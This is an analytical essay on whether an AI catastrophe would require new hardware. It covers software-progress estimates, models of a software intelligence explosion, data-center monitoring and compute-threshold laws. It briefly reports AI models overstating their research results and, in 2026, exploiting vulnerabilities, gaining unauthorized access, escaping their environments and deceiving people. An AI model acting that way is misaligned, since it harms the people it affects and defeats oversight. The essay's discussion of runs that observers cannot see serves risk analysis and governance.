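Some improvements save little compute in a small training run and a lot in a large one. This is good evidence for the view that AI catastrophe must wait for large advances in hardware, because developers can't get the same savings on smaller machines. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main ideas of the past decade. Most of the ideas they tested reduced the compute needed by less than 2× each, and those that worked equally well at every scale reduced it by less than 10× combined.

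The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the level of performance required. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level and only 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. The 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data multiplies this by 3.7, and the remaining changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. Ho's 2024 paper had estimated 22,000× for the same period. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100×.

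This makes a yearly rate of software progress harder to interpret. Suppose Transformers are 50 times as efficient as LSTMs with the computers of 2018 and 500 times as efficient with those of 2025. Measured against LSTMs, software would have improved tenfold in seven years, even without any new ideas since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with models that use only part of their network for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs as developers build bigger ones, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

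The 352-fold figure is very uncertain. The largest Transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 of GPT-3's total, so the estimate extrapolates the curves by several orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data, training after the main run, and everything discovered since 2023.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) similarly concludes that developers need a lot of compute to discover the best ideas as well as to use them. The evidence comes from published results and tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5×, compared with 10× to 50× for the Transformer at large scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did little for the small models on which researchers tested it in 2019, but became important once models grew.

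Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford the largest ones. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a fair point about who can compete with the leading companies, but it gives little support to the hardware precondition, because the world has tens of millions of H100-equivalents and researchers can already run a great many experiments of that size.

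### Reaching a known ability and reaching a new one

Better software can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a low score while contributing much less to the highest scores. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses MMLU-Pro scores to study 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed to reach a low score, one that the best models had passed by January 2023, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. But for the models with the highest scores, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The training compute of the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared by the whole field were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

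The hardware precondition concerns the second case. The first AI capable of causing a catastrophe will by definition have an ability that no earlier AI had, so its developer can't distill it from an existing one. The rates of 16× to 60× a year therefore exaggerate how quickly software could bring such an AI within reach of today's hardware. A defender of premise 4 should use the lower rates, which make the premise look better. For instance, software alone would take about 25 years to close the gap between Grok 4 and the short-horizon anchor at the 30 percent a year that Byrnes allows for learning algorithms. It would take about six years at 3× a year and less than three at 10×.

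But the results of Mertens and colleagues don't show that new abilities need new hardware. Developers used far more compute every year, so we can't infer from the record what they would have achieved with a fixed supply. The data also end before GPT-5, a notable exception. It came out a month after Grok 4 and scored about the same on Epoch AI's general index, with what Epoch AI very roughly estimates was an eighth of the training compute. Ho also observes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

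The evidence about scale also suggests that important improvements need large computers. This is a weaker claim than the precondition, because large computers already exist. At 20 percent utilization, the single site in New Carlisle could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the training compute of Grok 4. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 could perform about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in that time, more than 170 times Grok 4's training compute, though nobody could realistically combine them in one training run. An improvement that works only at ten times today's largest scale might therefore need a bigger share of the existing chips rather than better ones.

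These rates all describe language models, and other kinds of AI might improve at different rates. Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a new method that needs very little compute to train. He thinks researchers usually get close to the most efficient version of a method soon after they start using it. If that is right, language models have little room left for more efficient learning algorithms, which supports premise 4. But a new method could then become efficient almost as soon as somebody found it, and the slow progress of language models would not have predicted this. Byrnes considers the history of language models only weak evidence for his view.

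The faster rates become relevant once somebody has built a dangerous AI. If the first one takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and the compute needed to match it falls 16-fold a year, others could train an equivalent with 10²⁶ FLOP about 20 months later, so a fixed legal compute threshold would soon fail to cover equivalent systems. AI that does research might shorten the delay. Even if the first dangerous AI needs a large hardware advance, later ones may not, and one of those could cause the catastrophe.

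## Whether AI could improve itself on fixed hardware

The historical rates of software progress come from years when people did almost all the research and had more chips to use every year. If AI did the research instead, better software would mean more and better researchers, who could then improve the software again. This could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of hardware. Premise 4 would then fail quickly, because software could close a gap of several orders of magnitude before anyone built another data center.

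### When the loop speeds up

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because improvements get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Economists measure the net effect with a number, r. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software efficiency doubles r times.

Suppose that 1,000 AI researchers take over a field in which people have already done 1,000 researcher-years of work, and that each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If r is 1, the first doubling takes another 1,000 researcher-years, or one year. The next takes 2,000 researcher-years, but 2,000 AIs are now doing the work, so it also takes one year. Other values of r give very different results:

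| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 5 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so each doubling of research input has to yield more than one doubling of software efficiency.

In practice, researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, allow for this with the rule:

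next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. The example above assumes p is 1. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates are 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r. With those values, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before.

Most of the speed in their model therefore comes at the moment AI takes over from human researchers. They imagine an AI company replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. They estimate, partly from interviews with AI researchers, that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up lasting a year would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. In their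 simulations, more than three years of AI progress fit into one year about 60 percent of the time, and more than ten years did about 20 percent of the time.

Davidson and Houlden reach their estimate of 1.2 for r by repeatedly adjusting 1.4, Epoch AI's figure for computer vision. They double it because better software makes AI smarter as well as cheaper, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware with their own easy improvements, and to 1.2 because ideas will be harder to find by 2030. Without the initial doubling, the result would be about 0.6 and the loop would fizzle out. They allow for anything from 0.4 to 3.6 and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

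### How much software could still improve

Even with a high r, the loop must stop when software reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that these limits lie 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software that first automates AI research. They suppose that this AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would then need four orders of magnitude less training compute, or two to six given the uncertainty.

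Davidson and Houlden think an AI could also learn far more efficiently than a person. If the rules for language models apply to brains, a human lifetime provides far too little data for a network the size of the brain, and correcting this could make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better teaching material might add another factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from biological constraints such as slow signals a factor of 3 to 100. Together with several smaller gains, these multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of that range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

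These gains are much larger than any on record. The largest they cite is a hundredfold drop, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Their range also describes how much more capable an AI could become with the same training compute. They think there could be much less room to reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable AI, so an intelligence explosion inside a large data center wouldn't necessarily allow a small one to train an AI as capable as the result.

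Their starting point, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, gives some support to the view that catastrophe must wait for hardware advances. The run is 20 times as large as Grok 4's and would take the New Carlisle site more than two years at 20 percent utilization. If the self-improvement loop can't start with a smaller run, it may have to wait for more chips, though not for better ones.

### Experiments as a second input

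AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. On fixed hardware, their number could grow enormously while the compute for experiments stayed the same. How much this would limit progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is high, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder or designing better small ones, but if it is low, every idea needs its own large test and most of the new researchers have to wait for chips.

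Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula from economics, here with equal weight on the two inputs:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labor. If compute stays at 1 and research labor grows, the pace increases as follows:

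| Elasticity | 100 times the labor | 1 million times the labor | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitution) | 30 times | 250,000 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 (poor substitution) | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding AI researchers can speed up progress only to a limit. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows.

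### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024, with some years missing for three of the companies. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is above 1 if companies respond to a 1 percent fall in the relative price of compute by using over 1 percent more of it per employee, and below 1 if the increase is smaller.

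The companies increased their compute so much that the estimate came out at 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu then tried assuming that research progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as if researchers couldn't replace it. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

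The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

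### Why compute might not block the early stages

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that an intelligence explosion would end after less than a tenfold improvement if AI research resembled manufacturing. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and machinery in US factories at 0.7. Forethought calculates that this value would limit software progress to about six times its current pace. Other economic estimates give limits from 2 to about 100 times the current pace.

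Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labor many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses reorganize to make better use of whatever is plentiful. Reorganizing may take a business years, but fast-thinking AIs might do it in days or weeks.

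Another argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability, so both inputs grow. In an online discussion of their paper, Whitfill and Wu agreed that this could allow an explosion even with poor substitution. But it doesn't help if researchers need experiments that use a fixed share of the company's compute, because better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Forethought answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, since the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time.

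Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would then make little difference until research labor had grown about 100,000-fold. That seems a little optimistic, because the formula already gives a large difference with 1,000 times the labor. Research would go about 10 times as fast at the lower elasticity and 32 times as fast at the higher one.

Forethought's overall estimate is a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. On the same chips, a gain of that size would take a training run like Grok 4's past Cotra's short-horizon and genome anchors, and to within a factor of three of her medium-horizon anchor. Anyone who accepts even the 10 percent figure can't treat premise 4 as safe.

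### The case for better evidence

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r, whose central values range from about 0.8 to 4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced one of these estimates, 1.89 for language models, but they think the data behind all such estimates are too weak to settle the question.

Calculating r requires measuring how much research went into the progress. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as computer vision, which contributed a lot to a technique used in Transformers. Counting staff and chips at AI companies leaves out academic research. Progress is just as hard to measure, because researchers have only an average rate and have to assume that it was constant. The formula also comes from studies of whole economies, where research grows by a few percent a year. Taken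 literally, it implies that enough AI researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Fixed compute also lowers the returns. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending at a leading company. With an elasticity of 1, an explosion that increased only labor would therefore get about a third of the usual return. That lowers their estimate of 1.89 to 0.63, and their other estimates also fall below the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller reduction for compute.

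Ho and Whitfill prefer experiments to more modeling. A company could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each discovers, or test whether ideas that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The most informative tests would need as much hardware as a frontier training run, so very few organizations could do them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

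### Two models from autumn 2026

The two economic models that came out in September and October 2026 focus on how fast AI is taking over research, which companies can measure now. Earlier models mostly assumed that research was already fully automated.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test that multiplies three quantities. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

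They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of algorithms on ability is about 6.5 on the scale of Epoch AI's general index. So the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. One point is how much higher Claude Opus 4.8 scored than Claude Opus 4.7.

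The best models gained about 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them roughly four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. But the result is sensitive to the rate of software progress. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the reported gain.

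A loop that passes this test might still not last long. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. METR saw something like this when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while spending more on human researchers continued to bring gains. The agents' results come from a single run.

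Cunningham and colleagues also consider Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most important algorithms help mainly on large computers. If this is true of algorithms in general, progress on fixed hardware would stall. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they kept getting larger computers. If their hardware were fixed, they or their AIs would have reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs.

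Tadepalli's model, from October, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both.

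Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate assumes that the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold, so a small error in either rate could put the return below 1. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it would make an explosion harder.

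These models make it clearer what to watch, though they don't settle whether an explosion will happen. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

### AI doing research in 2026

Tests of whether AI can do AI research give mixed results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could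 have invented it.

OpenAI reports more success with shorter tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The figures cover only tasks that people gave to the agents, and the agents might do worse on the rest of the job.

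The OpenAI figures fit Tadepalli's finding that capability is improving quickly. But a software intelligence explosion also needs new ideas about how to train AI, and Epoch AI tested for such ideas more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 fell far short of the human method. However, one test of one method is a small sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Automated research also uses a lot of computing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. On fixed hardware, chips that are running AI researchers can't also run experiments. This is a reason to expect the compute bottleneck to matter, unless the AIs also make much better use of the experiments they can still run.

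### Byrnes's brain in a basement

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a different route that doesn't need a feedback loop. He argues that human intelligence relies on a fairly simple method that language models lack and that someone will eventually find. His evidence is the cortex, which he describes as a mostly uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets without any redesign of that brain.

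Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could learn everything from scratch on something like a single gaming processor, with 1,000 times less training compute than developers used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess implies about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is one-fiftieth of the raw count for a human lifetime, and ten H100 chips running at full speed could do it in a little over three weeks. He says the guess depends on many opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

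He also thinks that once the new method clearly looked like a path to human-level AI, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of work, and no more than about two calendar years. In AI 2027, the same step takes millions of person-years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman then takes little more than extra training.

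One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes replies that people can overlook valuable ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases, and that hard problems sometimes have elegant answers. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved despite a $1 million prize. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. This somewhat undermines his expectation that language models will help find the new method only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. If they can help solve problems like this, they may play a much larger part in finding the method, and it may arrive sooner than the 5 to 25 years he predicted.

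The most detailed reply to the essay came from a commenter who expects a much slower takeoff. The commenter argued that somebody will have a weaker version of the method before anyone has the complete one, and will probably combine it with language models or train it on human examples to get useful results sooner. A method with a simple core can also take a long time to develop. Modern language models took years, though a 30-page guide could explain most of what makes them work. Chess and Go programs took many years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of the best. The commenter estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

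Byrnes had asked critics what would slow the new method's progress from its first impressive results to superintelligence. The commenter answered that the method would be inefficient at first. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best experts, and researchers would take a while to bring this down. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, someone would have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

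This seems more likely than Byrnes's sudden jump, since new technologies usually start out inefficient. Hardware would also matter more, and the commenter thinks progress might at times depend on how fast companies can build chips. But 1,000 times the raw lifetime count is 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what xAI used to train Grok 4. The New Carlisle site could do that much computation in under three months, so even the slower version of Byrnes's scenario could begin on existing hardware.

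## Whether the advance would be seen in time

Premise 5, that people would see the hardware growing, is the reason not to worry yet for someone who thinks a catastrophe needs far more hardware than exists. But seeing the growth helps only if people see it early enough to act and can tell dangerous growth from the growth of earlier years.

An observer could watch for new hardware, a large training run on it, or a dangerous ability in the resulting model. These events become visible to different people at different times.

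| Event | Who knows first | When outsiders can know |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds the hardware | Chip makers, builders, power companies, local officials | Often a year or more before the site is complete |
| A developer trains a very large model | The developer and the owner of the chips | Regulators may hear during the run, the public usually after release |
| The model has a dangerous ability | The developer, if it runs the right tests | Often only after release |

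The closer an event is to the danger, the fewer people know about it and the less notice they get.

### Watching data centers from outside

Hardware is the easiest of the three to observe. So few companies make AI chips that researchers can estimate the world's total from those companies' finances. Epoch AI's count covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The spending also shows up in national statistics. In early 2026, investment in AI data centers and their equipment made up 1.4 percent of US output, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

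Epoch AI also tries to locate the chips. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images. A modern AI data center usually has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby, which together distinguish it from a warehouse. Builders in the United States must also apply for permits, and an application for an air quality permit often gives the number and size of the generators.

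Researchers can then estimate the computing power in two steps:

power for computing = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including supporting equipment

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, on one building at a Google site in Omaha, and calculated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. In other cases where Epoch AI had a figure for comparison, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure.

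Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now covers 96 sites, with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing. New Carlisle has the most power, at 1,037 megawatts, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has more computing capacity, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, compared with about 818,000 at New Carlisle by the latest estimate. Epoch AI has also assessed a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

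These sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). That gives useful warning, and it makes premise 5 convincing for an enormous advance. Nobody could build Cannell's 100 billion GPUs, or the power stations to run them, without the world noticing.

Smaller increases are harder to follow. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Some sites are small or obscure, some buildings reveal little from above, and many governments publish fewer permits than American ones. Other public lists vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.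 Observers therefore know the total number of chips better than their locations.

Better chips are also harder to see than more chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's power for computing will rise from 237 to 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, a factor of 1.7, while its computing capacity will rise from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of 4.5. The remaining factor of 2.7 comes from chips that do more computing per watt. A satellite image can show new cooling equipment but not which chips are inside the building, so Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from estimates of what the owner has bought.

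### Why construction is a poor warning

Rapid growth in AI hardware is a poor warning sign because it has been going on for years. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that would increase it tenfold in just under two years. Someone who decided in 2023 to start worrying once hardware was growing fast should have been worried ever since. Anyone waiting for a bigger advance therefore has to specify how big it must be.

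Suppose the necessary advance is a site with ten times the capacity of Colossus 2. If the trend in data center capacity continues, one could open in about two years. The fastest builders go from empty land to a working data center in less time than that, so an observer might have less than two years' notice.

Governments often need longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text came out in July 2024. Enforcement of most rules began in August 2026, and the last will apply from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). California was much faster with SB 53, its law on advanced AI, which it adopted in September 2025 and which took effect the following January. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose information, which is easier to arrange than stopping a project.

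Nobody can tell from looking at a building what its computers are doing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Epoch AI often doesn't know who is using a site, because AI companies often keep their agreements to rent chips secret, and it marks its guess that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site as "speculative". At 20 percent of capacity, Colossus 2 could do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over five days, and an outside observer would have no obvious way to tell that the run was happening.

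The advance might also be in software, which needs no construction. If Byrnes's guess of about 2 × 10²² FLOP for training a human-level AI is right, Colossus 2 could do the training in about 90 seconds at 20 percent of capacity. Even a small company could own enough chips for it, so people watching for new data centers would see nothing unusual.

This objection works only if premise 4 is false. A defender who is convinced that software can't close the gap can answer that the dangerous training run would need new hardware, which people would see. Premise 5 therefore can't make up for weaknesses in premise 4.

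### Who knows about training runs and abilities

A developer knows about a large training run well beforehand because, according to the AI Act's preamble, training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of computing resources in advance (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). The Act therefore requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a run before it ends.

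The duty applies to developers that put a model on the European market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets this to include some internal uses, such as processes essential for providing a service to others. A model that a laboratory uses only for its own research might not count. This gap is important because a software intelligence explosion would consist of this kind of use.

Dangerous abilities are harder to detect than training runs. Even the developer may not think to test for them, and the preamble to the AI Act says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*). Laboratories also keep some models unreleased, so the public's idea of what AI can do is always somewhat out of date.

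Regulators have begun to get more access. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before that date (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

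### No fire alarm

Even when people see a sign of danger, they may not act on it. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates this with an experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968. Eight groups of three students filled out a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. Five groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

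Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so they all try to seem calm while checking how others react. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it and knows the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argues that there will be signs that AGI is approaching, but no clear warning. People can always say that an impressive result only shows the task was easier than they had thought, and sometimes they are right. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about general intelligence.

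Experts may not recognize the signs either. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was 50 years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one at the University of Chicago. By then Fermi knew how to do it, but most physicists outside the project did not. Yudkowsky concludes that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but everyone else estimates it from what they know themselves.

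Yudkowsky also describes a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One expected that scores on a test of common-sense language understanding, then between 50 and 60 percent, would not reach 80. A few months later, new work had raised them to as much as 70 percent. The prediction still held, but Yudkowsky argues that people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years shouldn't be confident about the next several decades.

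His other evidence is a survey of 352 AI researchers. The combined forecast of those asked about every occupation gave machines an even chance of being able to do them all within 121 years. Among those asked about every task instead, the forecast was 44 years. A commenter noted that the first group had already given dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. That could partly explain the gap, but it doesn't make either forecast more reliable.

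Yudkowsky advised people to act without waiting for agreement. In an excerpt in the *October 2017 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, he warned that those who wait will, at best, act too late to help much.

One commenter who expected AI to take longer replied that seeing no sign of it is still weak evidence that it isn't close. That is right, but the evidence is very weak if the signs would look much the same either way. Another commenter compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, so it is rational to expect a long wait even just before the last roll. The comparison fits research that depends on an unpredictable idea, but not a construction project, where people can see how much is left to build. It therefore supports Yudkowsky's argument less if AI has to wait for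 hardware.

The best reply was that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood. If so, society could choose a somewhat arbitrary event in advance and train people to respond to it. A hardware milestone is a good candidate because people can count chips, and it is much harder to dispute whether a site has a million of them than whether a model is intelligent. People would still have to agree on which number should set off the alarm, and estimates of how much compute a dangerous AI needs differ by many orders of magnitude.

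Events since 2017 mostly support Yudkowsky. He thought skeptics were waiting for signs such as an AI that seemed smart in conversation, and a later commenter observed that ChatGPT already did. That didn't produce agreement. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reported in *Trust but Verify* that models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The EU has backed a proposal by 22 countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, and its technology chief has pointed to AI agents that escaped their environments and deceived people. But President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

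The EU and several US states have passed laws on severe AI risks without waiting for everyone to agree. Many of these laws rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation chosen in advance.

### What the thresholds require

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. The Commission's guidelines take 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer of a model above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

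California's compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run. Most duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and in October 2025 only a few models were above the compute threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The act requires large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours, and register with the state by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has a similar law starting in 2027. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI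 Laws* (2026).

No international cap on compute is in force, and proposed caps vary widely. *Keep the Future Human* suggests limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running it. Researchers at MIRI have proposed a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Effect above the threshold |
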